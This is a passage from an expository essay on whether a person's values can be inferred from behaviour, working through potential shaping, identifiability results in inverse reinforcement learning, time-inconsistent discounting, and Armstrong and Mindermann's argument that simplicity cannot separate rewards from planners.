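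The *action value* of a choice is the total discounted reward from making it now and acting optimally afterwards. If Ruth is in B, she stays there and collects $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. If she is in A, joining puts her in B a month later, which is worth $0.9\times10=9$, and waiting a month to join is worth $0.9\times9=8.1$. Jane gets 9 for joining and nothing afterwards, so joining is also worth 9 to her and waiting a month is worth 8.1. Once she is in B, staying is worth 0. Quitting gives her a reward of $-10$, but she can rejoin a month later, so it is worth $-10+0.9\times9=-1.9$.

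| State | Action | Ruth's reward | Ruth's action value | Jane's reward | Jane's action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| A | Switch | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | Stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Switch | 0 | 8.1 | −10 | −1.9 |

For both women, the gap between the better and the worse action is 0.9 in A and 1.9 in B. The Boltzmann formula uses only these gaps, so with $\beta=1$ each woman joins 71 percent of the time when she is off the rota and stays 87 percent of the time when she is on it. An observer therefore could not tell which woman was which from their choices, including their mistakes, however many the observer saw.

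The two reward functions are related by *potential shaping*:

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=R_2(s,a,s')-R_1(s,a,s').$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next one, and the *potential* $\Phi$ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. In the example, $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=10$, so staying in B pays Jane $1+0.9\times10-10=0$. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the transformation in 1999, when they were looking for extra rewards that could speed up a learning agent's training without changing which policy was best. It works because over any course of events the added terms cancel, except for one:

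$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every future that begins in the same state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the choice between those futures is unaffected.

The difference between Ruth and Jane still matters a good deal. If the food bank put each of them on the rota without asking, Ruth would go from a position worth 9 to one worth 10. Jane would go from 9 to 0, because she would have missed the pleasure of joining and would now have something she would hate to quit.

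Or suppose that reflection would free a person of guilt about quitting. Ruth feels none, so she would not change. Jane would still get 9 for joining but would lose nothing by leaving, so she would quit and rejoin every other month. By the test in the first section, behavior of this kind does not identify what Ruth and Jane would value after reflection.

Cao and colleagues show that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any choice of values for the states, exactly one reward function based on state and action produces that policy and those values. Behavior therefore puts no limit on how good or bad a person finds her situations. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, but behavior provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves $n$ degrees of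 freedom, or two in the example.

(Their agent values randomness for its own sake, unlike a Boltzmann-rational one, but Skalse and colleagues find that both leave the same ambiguity.) *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states and actions to very general spaces, including continuous ones. It finds the same ambiguity there, as well as ambiguity over events that have no chance of happening.

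### What other kinds of data leave open

Skalse and colleagues catalogued such ambiguities. Each row of the table below assumes unlimited data, a known environment, a known discount rate and, where choices are noisy, a known $\beta$.

| What the observer sees | What can still vary |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational choices | Potential shaping; how reward is spread over an action's possible results |
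| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of events | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of the same stretches | The scale of the rewards, and in some environments much more |
| Choices between gambles over whole courses of events | The same as for noisy comparisons of whole courses, plus the scale |

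Perfectly rational behavior reveals the least about a person's values. If Ruth never erred, she would act the same as someone who got 1,000 for each month on the rota, since both would join at once and stay. She might also show only part of her policy, because if she began in B, she would never leave, and nobody would see what she would do in A. A Boltzmann-rational person, by contrast, takes every available action some of the time.

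The volunteer in the first section, who had a 0.6 chance of ending up tired if she went to a shift rested, gives an example of spreading reward over possible results. A shift might be worth 5 to her whether or not she comes home tired, or it might be worth 11 if she comes home still rested and 1 if she comes home tired, which averages $0.4\times11+0.6\times1=5$. Her choices depend only on the average, so we cannot tell from them whether she minds being tired.

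Asking people to compare courses of events can reveal more about their values than watching them act, depending on which courses they compare. If every course begins in A, where the potential is 0, Ruth and Jane assign the same total to each one, so they give the same answers. They disagree when some courses begin in B. Ruth prefers starting on the rota to starting off it and joining, by 10 to 9, whereas Jane prefers starting off it and joining, by 9 to 0.

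Comparisons of short stretches are more revealing still, because the observer can set a single step against nothing at all. If a person chooses the step with probability $P$, its reward is

$$R(s,a,s')=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

With $\beta=1$, Ruth would choose one month of staying in B over nothing 73 percent of the time, which gives a reward of 1. Jane would choose it half the time, which gives 0.

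This is the most favorable row in the table, but Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise. If a person always picked the better stretch, her choices would reveal only how she ranks the stretches, not how much better one is than another, so they may not settle which gamble she should take. The question is also an odd one to ask a person, because answering it as the formula requires means Jane must judge a month on the rota without thinking about what she would have to do to get off it.

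### Fixing the payoff of one action

Economists had met this problem earlier. John Rust showed in 1994 that models of dynamic discrete choice are not identified in general, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out what an economist must assume before people's choices determine their payoffs: how the private reasons that make those choices vary are distributed, how much people discount the future, and what one reference action is worth to them, now and later. Exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions then fits the data, but different assumptions would produce another set that fits just as well.

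The discount rate alone makes a large difference. Magnac and Thesmar cite a proof by Manski that, for any model of a forward-looking person, a model of someone who ignores the future fits the same choices. Someone with $\gamma=0$ who got 0.9 from joining, 1.9 from each month of staying on the rota and nothing otherwise would behave exactly like Ruth and Jane. The observer could tell such models apart if he knew of two situations that a person valued equally in themselves but that led to different futures. The difference in her behavior between them would generally show how much the future counted to her.

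Researchers usually assume the payoff of the reference action, which Kang calls the *anchor action*. In Rust's well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the model specifies its cost in advance. Behavior reveals the gaps between action values. Together with the anchor's assumed payoff, these gaps determine the value of each state, and the remaining payoffs follow by subtraction.

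Let $V(s)$ be the value of being in state $s$ and acting well from then on. Suppose the observer of our volunteers has found gaps of 0.9 in A and 1.9 in B, and assumes that staying has zero reward in both states. Staying is the better action in B, so $V(B)=0.9V(B)$ and $V(B)=0$. In A, staying is 0.9 worse than joining, so $V(A)-0.9=0.9V(A)$ and $V(A)=9$. The observer therefore recovers Jane's reward function, in which the reward for joining is $9-0.9\times0=9$ and the reward for quitting is $(0-1.9)-0.9\times9=-10$.

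If he instead assumes that switching brings no reward, the same data give $V(A)=9$ and $V(B)=10$, which are Ruth's values. Each assumption would lead him to the same values whichever woman he had watched.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalization that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is fair if the aim is to reproduce someone's behavior in the same surroundings, because Ruth's rewards and Jane's do so equally well. But the choice of anchor matters if the aim is to find out what she values, because it determines whether we conclude that she enjoys belonging or joining. A bus company can look up the price of an engine on an invoice, but there is no such record of what it is worth to a person to leave her life as it is.

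Pooling data from many people makes their values even harder to identify if they differ in ways the economist cannot see. Magnac and Thesmar consider a population with two hidden types. Even if the discount rate and the distribution of private reasons are fixed, one type's behavior can be almost anything within certain bounds, because the other type's behavior can be whatever makes the two together match the data.

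### The same values in other circumstances

If Ruth and Jane cared less about the future, their behavior would no longer match. With the rewards held fixed, the gap in A is $\gamma$ for Ruth and $9(1-\gamma)$ for Jane, which are equal only at $\gamma=0.9$. At $\gamma=0.5$ the gaps are 0.5 and 4.5, so with $\beta=1$ Ruth joins 62 percent of the time and Jane 99 percent. In B the gaps are 1.5 and 5.5.

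Researchers have turned this observation into theorems. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who watches someone act in several suitably chosen environments can recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant. Cao and colleagues need only two environments. If two agents have the same reward function but different discount rates or transitions, and their decision problems differ in the right way, their policies together identify the reward up to a constant.

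In the example, suppose the observer watches Ruth at $\gamma=0.9$ and also at $\gamma=0.5$. At each rate, he can write every reward as an action value minus the discounted value of the next state. The reward for joining is $V(A)-0.9V(B)$ at the higher rate and $W(A)-0.5W(B)$ at the lower, where $W$ stands for the values at the lower rate. The reward is the same at both rates, so he can set the two expressions equal. Doing this for all four rewards gives four equations in four unknown values, and every solution has $V(B)-V(A)=1$. For Jane, the difference would be −9. The observer can thus recover Ruth's reward function up to an unknown additive constant.

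Ruth's behavior can't reveal that constant because the months go by whatever she does. If her reward were 2 lower every month, all her rewards would be negative and she would still make the same choices. Her behavior could reveal the constant only if some action ended the sequence, so that she had to compare continuing with stopping.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that is easier to check. Let $T^i_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, let $I$ be the identity matrix, and let $|\mathcal S|$ be the number of states. Two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

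$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|\mathcal S|-1.$$

There are $2|\mathcal S|$ unknown values, one for each state in each environment. The condition requires the equations to leave only one degree of freedom, the constant. In the example there are four unknowns and the rank is 3.

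Rolland and colleagues prove that the condition fails, however many environments the observer adds, if some feature of the world changes independently of the person's actions and everything else in the model. For example, the volunteer may love sunny days or be indifferent to them, but she cannot affect the weather, so a bonus for sunshine changes none of her choices in any environment of this kind. This seems to me the most serious limit for anyone interested in values as a whole. People care about many things they cannot affect, such as whether strangers on another continent are well, and behavior alone does not show how much they care.

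The data that the theorems require are also hard to find. Two people rarely have the same values but different degrees of patience. One person's patience may change over her life, but her other values may have changed too. Small differences in patience are of little use in practice. At $\gamma=0.89$, Ruth would join 71 percent of the time and Jane 73 percent. Unlimited data would distinguish them, but Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policy become large errors in the reward.

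A deadline may be a more realistic source of variation. Suppose the volunteer will move away in a month, after which nothing in the problem matters to her. Ruth gains nothing by joining now, so if she is in A she joins half the time. Jane still gets her 9 and almost always joins. Cao and colleagues show that a known end date can identify the reward up to a constant if the rewards stay the same throughout, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the person's actions lead to sufficiently varied futures. Magnac and Thesmar had found that a final date does not help by itself, but they let payoffs differ from one period to the next. The deadline therefore helps because we assume her tastes stay the same as it approaches, but people who are about to leave a place may well start to see it differently.

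### Does it matter what happens, or only what she does?

People's circumstances change more often than their patience does, so new transitions look like the more promising kind of variation, but whether they can separate Ruth from Jane depends on an assumption about the form of the reward.

Suppose attempts to switch now fail half the time. If rewards depend on what a person does in a given state, Jane gets 9 for every attempt to join, even when it fails. The gap in A is then 0.82 for Ruth and 1.64 for Jane, so the observer can tell them apart. If rewards depend on the outcome, Jane gets 9 only when she succeeds, and the gap in A is 0.82 for both.

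The shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ depends on $s'$, the state a person ends up in. If rewards may depend on $s'$ too, Jane's reward is a shaped version of Ruth's under any transitions, so the cancellation always works. If rewards may depend only on the state and the action, the observer has to replace $\Phi(s')$ with its average over the possible next states. That average changes when the transitions change, so a reward that produced the same behavior as Ruth's in the old environment no longer does so in the new one. Different discount rates help the observer tell the rewards apart in both cases, because $\gamma$ appears in the shaping term.

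New transitions can still narrow the other ambiguity, about how reward is spread over results. If the volunteer now comes home tired nine times in ten, a shift is worth an average of 5 to her if she doesn't mind being tired, and $0.1\times11+0.9\times1=2$ if she does. But one new environment may settle little, since Skalse and colleagues prove that the remaining ambiguity is enough to undermine predictions about new environments.

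Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell let reward depend only on the current state, while Cao and colleagues let it depend on the state and the action. The choice can matter because an observer who leaves out how a person reached her current state is assuming that she does not care how she got there. A modeler can usually add extra states that record this history, but the observer may have no data on them.

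Behavior can sometimes refute an assumption of this kind. If a volunteer's reward depended only on whether she was on the rota that month, joining and staying would have the same benefit, which is being in B next month instead of A. The gaps in the two states would then be equal. Gaps of 0.9 and 1.9 rule that out, but they do not rule out a reward that depends on both the state and the action, which is the kind both women have.

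Some environments also reveal more than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds that have the same features in different layouts. Even with unlimited feedback, one layout leaves a strictly larger set of possible rewards than the other. A reward learned in the more revealing layout works in both, while a reward learned in the less revealing one can fail when the layout changes. The difference depends on which features the available routes trade off against each other. Similarly, if a person has never had to choose between helping someone and having company, her behavior doesn't show which she would choose.

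### When plans change with time

So far, the volunteers have discounted the future *exponentially*, by the same proportion for each extra month. Many experiments suggest that *hyperbolic* discounting describes people better. It gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+kt)$ for some positive $k$. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so people can make plans they later abandon.

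Skalse and Abate (2024) use the example of a gym in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. With $k=1$, the plan is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$ at the outset, which is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so going home is better.

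Her behavior depends on how she handles this conflict. A *resolute* person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person predicts that she would go home, so she never buys it. All three have the same rewards and the same discounting. With exponential discounting they would all act the same way, because it is the only kind under which plans never reverse.

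Suppose the person is naive, and the observer knows this, her exact discounting, and that she makes Boltzmann errors with $\beta=1$. He sees her buy a membership 73 percent of the time and exercise 27 percent of the time once she has one. These figures fit the rewards just given, but they fit equally well if buying a membership is worth 1 to her, exercising is worth −1, and there are no later benefits.

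| | Buy | Exercise | Benefits | Advantage of buying, as she sees it | Advantage of exercising, as she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 |
| Likes buying memberships | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose we idealize her by making her consistent over time, with exponential discounting at $\gamma=0.9$. If she wants to be fit, exercising is then worth $-16+0.9\times30=11$, so she should go. If she just likes buying memberships, exercising is still worth −1, so she should stay at home. Correcting her impatience is among the most modest idealizations proposed, yet her behavior does not identify whether she would exercise after it.

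Skalse and Abate prove that this is the normal case. Their result covers resolute, naive and sophisticated people in nearly any environment where every course of events ends within a fixed number of steps. Unless the weight a person gives the next step relative to the present equals $\gamma$, every reward function she might have produces the same behavior as another that has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with factor $\gamma$. Ordinary potential shaping is a milder problem, because the same actions are optimal under Ruth's rewards and Jane's as long as the situation doesn't change.

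The observer at the gym had also been told that the person was naive and how she discounted the future. Without that knowledge, he could not rule out that she discounts exponentially, enjoys buying memberships and dislikes exercise. Someone like that would behave in exactly the same way but would have no impatience to correct.

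## What if we do not know how people depart from rationality?

The observers of Ruth, Jane and the woman at the gym knew exactly how these people turned their rewards into choices, but nobody knows this about a real person. People forget things, misjudge odds and give in to temptation, more in some situations than in others. An observer therefore has to infer both a person's reward function and her planner from the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, without further assumptions, her behavior is compatible with any reward function. They also argue that favoring simple explanations would not help, though they have proved only part of this.

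### One habit, four explanations

Suppose Sam keeps a cake in the kitchen and eats a slice every night.

| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for not eating | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is rational and likes cake | 1 | 0 | Take the action with the higher reward |
| He is anti-rational and dislikes cake | −1 | 0 | Take the action with the lower reward |
| He has a fixed routine and doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Eat cake, whatever the rewards |
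| He is weak-willed and wants to be healthy | −1 | 0 | Take the higher reward, unless something sweet is within reach; then eat it |

All four explanations fit Sam's behavior, but they have different implications for a friend who wants to help. If Sam likes cake, she should leave it where it is. If he is weak-willed or anti-rational, she should hide it. If he doesn't care, what she does makes no difference. Idealizing Sam by making him choose well would likewise keep him eating cake in the first case and stop him in the weak-willed and anti-rational cases.

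A similar list exists for any behavior. For every reward function $R$ and every policy $\pi$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R)=\pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$. Then $p(R)=\pi$ for every $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. Sam's fixed routine is a planner of this kind, and it would fit a reward of 1,000 for not eating just as well as a reward of 0.

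The identified set for Sam's rewards therefore contains every reward function. Ruth and Jane's observer was better off because he at least knew how much was at stake in each of their choices.

Thinking in probabilities doesn't help either. Suppose an observer starts out 60 percent confident that Sam is rational, 1 percent that he is anti-rational, 9 percent that he has a routine and 30 percent that he is weak-willed. Each explanation predicts with certainty that Sam will eat the cake, so after 10,000 nights the observer will hold exactly the same four numbers. In general, the probability of a policy given a reward function is

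$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

and the observer cannot calculate it without $P(p)$, which is his opinion about how people plan before he has watched anyone. (Researchers who infer the preferences of AI language models have to make such assumptions too. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the value of an action can change with the assumed planning even if the preferences stay fixed.)

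### Watching Sam everywhere

New environments helped Ruth's observer because he knew how she planned, so he could learn something about her rewards from any change in her choices. Sam's observer could also try new environments, watching Sam in a house without cake, in a café where a slice costs \$50, and on the day a doctor tells Sam he has diabetes.

We can treat all these situations as states in one large decision problem. Sam's policy is then a list of what he does in each state, and the proof works as before, with a planner that ignores the rewards and returns that list. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the whole list, so they can't learn anything by watching Sam further.

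Experiments can rule out particular routines, but not the possibility that Sam is following some routine. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes that a system is trying to influence something only if it would act differently when its actions had different effects. If we replaced Sam's cake with a tasteless copy and he stopped eating it, we would probably conclude that he had not been following a routine. But this result rules out only the routine "eat whatever is on the plate". He could still be following the routine "eat it if it is sweet, otherwise leave it", and we could lengthen that routine to fit the result of each new experiment.

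The proof as it stands still applies if we ask Sam what he wants, because answering is another action that a planner can return.

### What a cautious helper can guarantee

A helper who can't tell which explanation is right might look for a course of action that is reasonably safe under all of them. The usual measure of how badly she does is *regret*, the difference between the reward Sam could have had and the reward he gets. If $V_R^\pi$ is the total reward when the helper follows policy $\pi$ and Sam's reward function is $R$, and $V_R^*$ is the best total she could have achieved, her regret is

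$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)=V_R^*-V_R^\pi.$$

Suppose she decides each night whether Sam gets cake. Either cake is worth 1 to him and going without is worth −1, or the reverse. If she always provides cake, her regret is 0 a night in the first case and 2 in the second. If she provides it every other night, he averages 0 in both cases, so her regret averages 1. This halves her worst-case regret, and no other schedule would make it lower.

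The general argument pairs each reward function $R$ with its negative, $-R$. Whatever a policy gains under one, it loses under the other, so the two regrets have a fixed sum:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)+\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,-R)=V_R^*+V_{-R}^*=\max_{\pi'}V_R^{\pi'}-\min_{\pi'}V_R^{\pi'}.$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the best and worst policies for $R$, which is the most anyone could lose. At least one of the two regrets must be half of this or more. If we choose the $R$ with the largest gap, we get

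$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

So whatever the helper does, Sam might have rewards under which the helper does at least half as badly as the worst possible helper.

Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proved it for robots that learn their rewards through faulty sensors. In one of the paper's examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. If the sensor could be faulty in any way, the robot cannot rule out that the shower reading is correct and all the others are wrong.

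A referee for NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that published Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, complained that the theorem was therefore not new. The referee was right, because an unknown planner distorts the evidence about Sam's rewards much as an unknown fault distorts the robot's. The referee was also right that the paper's main contribution is its argument about simplicity.

A helper who acts on her best guess can do worse than the bound. If she maximizes $R$ and the true reward is $-R$, she has picked the worst policy available. But the bound depends on $-R$ being a serious possibility. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly proves that every policy loses at least half the attainable value in the worst case, but only when the set of possible reward functions is rich enough. If the helper could assume that people rarely pursue the opposite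 of what they want, the proof would no longer apply.

Another referee pointed out that existing methods perform well without recovering the true reward. Such methods are enough for a robot that only copies Sam, but not for one that must idealize him, because idealizing him means choosing better than he does.

### Does a preference for simplicity help?

Scientists often find that several theories fit the data equally well, and they usually prefer the simplest. Similarly, some explanations of human behavior look needlessly complicated.

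In *toy model of preference bias and extra information*, Armstrong describes a woman bidding for chocolate in an auction where her best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to her. Milk chocolate is worth €40 to her and dark chocolate €30. But before each sale the announcer mentions either 60 or 0, and her bid moves €10 toward that number, an effect psychologists call *anchoring bias*. She bids €50 for milk chocolate and €40 for dark after hearing 60, and €30 and €20 after hearing 0.

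She would make the same bids if she had no bias and simply enjoyed naming prices close to numbers she had just heard. She would also make them if she valued dark chocolate at €40 and milk at €30, but the word "sweet" in the description of the milk chocolate raised her bid for it by €10 and the word "sour" lowered her bid for the dark by €10. Those words might distort her judgment or change how much she enjoys the chocolate. The two explanations of the anchoring and three of the chocolate give six combinations of planner and reward that fit her bids exactly.

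An obvious experiment is to let her choose the number the announcer mentions. If she enjoys matching numbers, she should choose 0, so that she can match it with a low bid. If she is biased and knows it, she might choose the amount she would have bid anyway, to cancel the bias. Even if she does the latter, we can still say she is perfectly rational by adding another reward, for choosing numbers close to her own valuation, but this looks like an excuse. Armstrong replies that it looks like one only because we already assume a lot about people, such as that they want more money and would consider a random number irrelevant. To find out whether simplicity is enough without such assumptions, we need to define it.

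Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that prints a full description of a thing. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list of results itself. Let $K(p,R)$ be the complexity of a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ together.

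They then construct three *degenerate* pairs, which fit any policy $\pi$ without telling us anything about the person:

- The planner always returns $\pi$, and the reward is always zero.
- The planner is *greedy*, meaning that it takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.

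These are the routine, rational and anti-rational explanations of Sam's nightly choice in the table. If we extend them to his entire life, the routine explanation implies that he wants nothing, the rational one that he loves doing exactly what he does, and the anti-rational one that he hates all of it and always does what he hates most.

None of these pairs can be much more complex than the simplest explanation of Sam's behavior. Take any pair $(p,R)$ that fits. A few extra lines of program apply $p$ to $R$, which gives $\pi$, and a few more turn $\pi$ into any of the degenerate pairs. So for each degenerate pair $D$,

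$$K(D)\le K(p,R)+c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra lines and doesn't depend on Sam. If a sensible explanation of his behavior took a billion bits and $c$ were 500, no degenerate pair would need more than 1,000,000,500. Simplicity could favor the sensible explanation by at most 500 bits, whereas nothing in the proof limits how far it could favor a degenerate one.

The same reasoning applies to reversed values. Define $-p$ as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

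$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behavior unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the explanation. For example, the sensible explanation of Sam's behavior may be that he wants to be healthy but gives in to cake. Another explanation of almost the same length is that he wants to be ill and, apart from the cake, consistently does the opposite of what he wants.

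Two explanations of almost the same length can still differ greatly in probability. In the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the minus signs add 10 bits, the sensible explanation would be about 1,000 times more probable than the reversed one. Further data would never change these odds, because the two explanations make the same predictions.

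However, it is not obvious which of the two should have the minus signs. A programmer can write a planner that maximizes reward or one that minimizes cost with the same amount of code. The proof implies only that the two lengths differ by at most $c$, and either could be the longer one.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If we also count how long a program takes to run, the zero-reward pair still does well, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a pair that combines a fixed routine for half of Sam's situations with a custom-made reward for the other half.

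### Is the sensible explanation more complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation, one that agrees with human judgments about what Sam wants and where he goes wrong, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their arguments are mostly qualitative, because defining "sensible" precisely would require solving much of the problem.

One argument is that people depart from rationality in very detailed ways. In a well-known study, people's willingness to pay for goods varied with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of a person would have to include why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and exactly how strong it is for that person.

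Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgments about rationality depend on who makes them. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices in a famous puzzle about gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If so, an explanation of Sam's behavior includes information about the person explaining it, which is not in the behavior. Finally, they point out that people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates desires from mistakes.

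These arguments are weaker than they look. The sensible explanation could be extremely complex and still be the simplest one available, because Sam's behavior is extremely complex too. The shortest program that reproduces everything he does might first compute what he wants and then how temptation interferes. In that case, the sensible explanation would be at least as short as the degenerate ones, and everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove would still be true. The long, unsuccessful search for a simple rule is also poor evidence, since nobody has found a short program that predicts human behavior either.

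Their best argument concerns the size of Sam's mistakes. Given a planner and a reward function, we can calculate how far each of his choices falls short of the best one. This is easy for the degenerate pairs, because the shortfall is always zero or always the same. For a sensible pair, the shortfalls form an enormous table, in which eating cake might be a small mistake on his birthday and a large one just after a diagnosis of diabetes. A program for the sensible pair must contain enough information to produce both his behavior and this table. If there is no short way to calculate the table from the behavior, that program must be longer than one for a degenerate pair. The NeurIPS referee who had called a version of this assumption unjustified was convinced by their explanation of it.

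But there might be a short way. A program that predicts the tides may calculate the Moon's position as an intermediate step, so printing that position adds almost nothing to the program's length. Sam's wants and mistakes could likewise be intermediate steps. The conjecture is still plausible, because evolution had no particular reason to build brains whose shortest description uses one reward function and one planner. If the conjecture were false, the sensible explanation would be shorter than the degenerate ones by at most $c$ bits, and its reversal would still be almost as short.

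The argument may also seem to imply that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by laws together with starting conditions, and these explanations also have degenerate rivals, such as an empty starting state plus a "law" that lists every event in history. But rival laws usually disagree about what would happen under untried conditions, so physicists can test them by creating those conditions. Sam's policy already covers every condition he could face, and the rival explanations agree about all of them.

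### The choice of language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. The complexities that any two languages assign can differ only by up to a fixed limit, but for some pairs of languages that limit is arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails in some languages, such as one in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation of Sam and every other explanation is very long. They therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which constructing the degenerate pairs adds at most $c$ bits, for some $c$ that seems low.

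The referee asked for an upper limit on the constants in the submitted version, since the result means little if they are large. The published version doesn't give a figure for $c$. Still, picking the best-scoring option takes only a short loop in most ordinary programming languages, so $c$ is probably tiny compared with a description of everything a person would do.

Choosing a language with the answer built in is cheating. A less extreme choice is a language whose basic terms are concepts people already have, such as wanting, forgetting and giving in. In that language, "Sam wants to be healthy but can't resist cake" might be very short.

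In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that the sensible explanation of a person feels simple to us because of our instincts, and would not be simple for an observer without them. Similarly, "Thor is angry" seems a simple explanation of thunder to people who understand anger instinctively, but a program that simulated anger would be much longer than one for the equations of electromagnetism.

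This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that simplicity can replace assumptions about people, because choosing the human-like language is itself such an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake *normative assumptions*, and observation alone cannot supply them. The proof applies to human observers too. Since people often agree about what others want, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions.

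### Looking inside the brain

So far, the observer has known only what Sam does. Two programs can do the same thing in different ways, so studying his brain might reveal which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and give an example from poker.

Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. She must either call, in which case they compare hands, or fold. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confident play that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other here, yet both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might be able to tell which one she has. An Alice who wants the money would estimate her chances of winning from the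 cards and call if they are above one half, while an Alice who wants to flatter Bob would estimate them from his manner and call if they are below one half.

This works only if we know that a quantity in the procedure stands for Alice's chance of winning. We may be able to learn this from a program's variable names, but a brain has no such labels. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes knowing an agent's algorithm from knowing which parts of it are the agent's beliefs, preferences and means of selecting actions. We can label the same wiring diagram in several ways. We could swap "beliefs" and "preferences", or we could treat both as just wires and count everything else as the part that selects actions. That last labeling is the zero-reward pair again, and it is simpler than a sensible labeling because it needs fewer boundaries.

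An earlier post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes a machine whose complete program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press another button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The machine may want to press the first button, in which case the switch interferes. It may want to press the second and need the switch to let it do so. Or the switch may change what it wants. Knowing the program doesn't tell us which of these is true, although the machine is so simple that it may be wrong to say it wants anything. A brain has far more structure, which might rule out more interpretations.

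A reader of *Learning human preferences* defended this possibility with the example of a hockey game. When the teams change ends, only the direction of play changes, so it is much easier to describe what happens next if we have described the teams' aims separately from their skills. Similarly, if one part of Sam's brain changed when, and only when, his goals did, a short description of his brain might well separate that part from the rest. Armstrong replied that a division that people find easy might not be easy for an observer without our understanding of minds, and that this is worth investigating empirically.

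The reader may be right, and brain data would then be better evidence than behavior. But even if we found the part of the brain that deals with goals, we would not know whether strong activity there means that Sam wants something or dreads it. We could watch whether he approaches or avoids it, or ask him, but to interpret the result we would again have to assume something about his planner.

### Should simplicity decide what someone values?

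Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. Armstrong later went further and argued that attributing preferences to a person means taking a *stance*, a way of interpreting her that we adopt for some purpose, rather than stating a fact about her. He adapted the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described how we predict something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it should believe and want. Dennett's stance succeeds if it predicts well, but good predictions are not enough for Armstrong's purpose, which is to find out what would satisfy a person.

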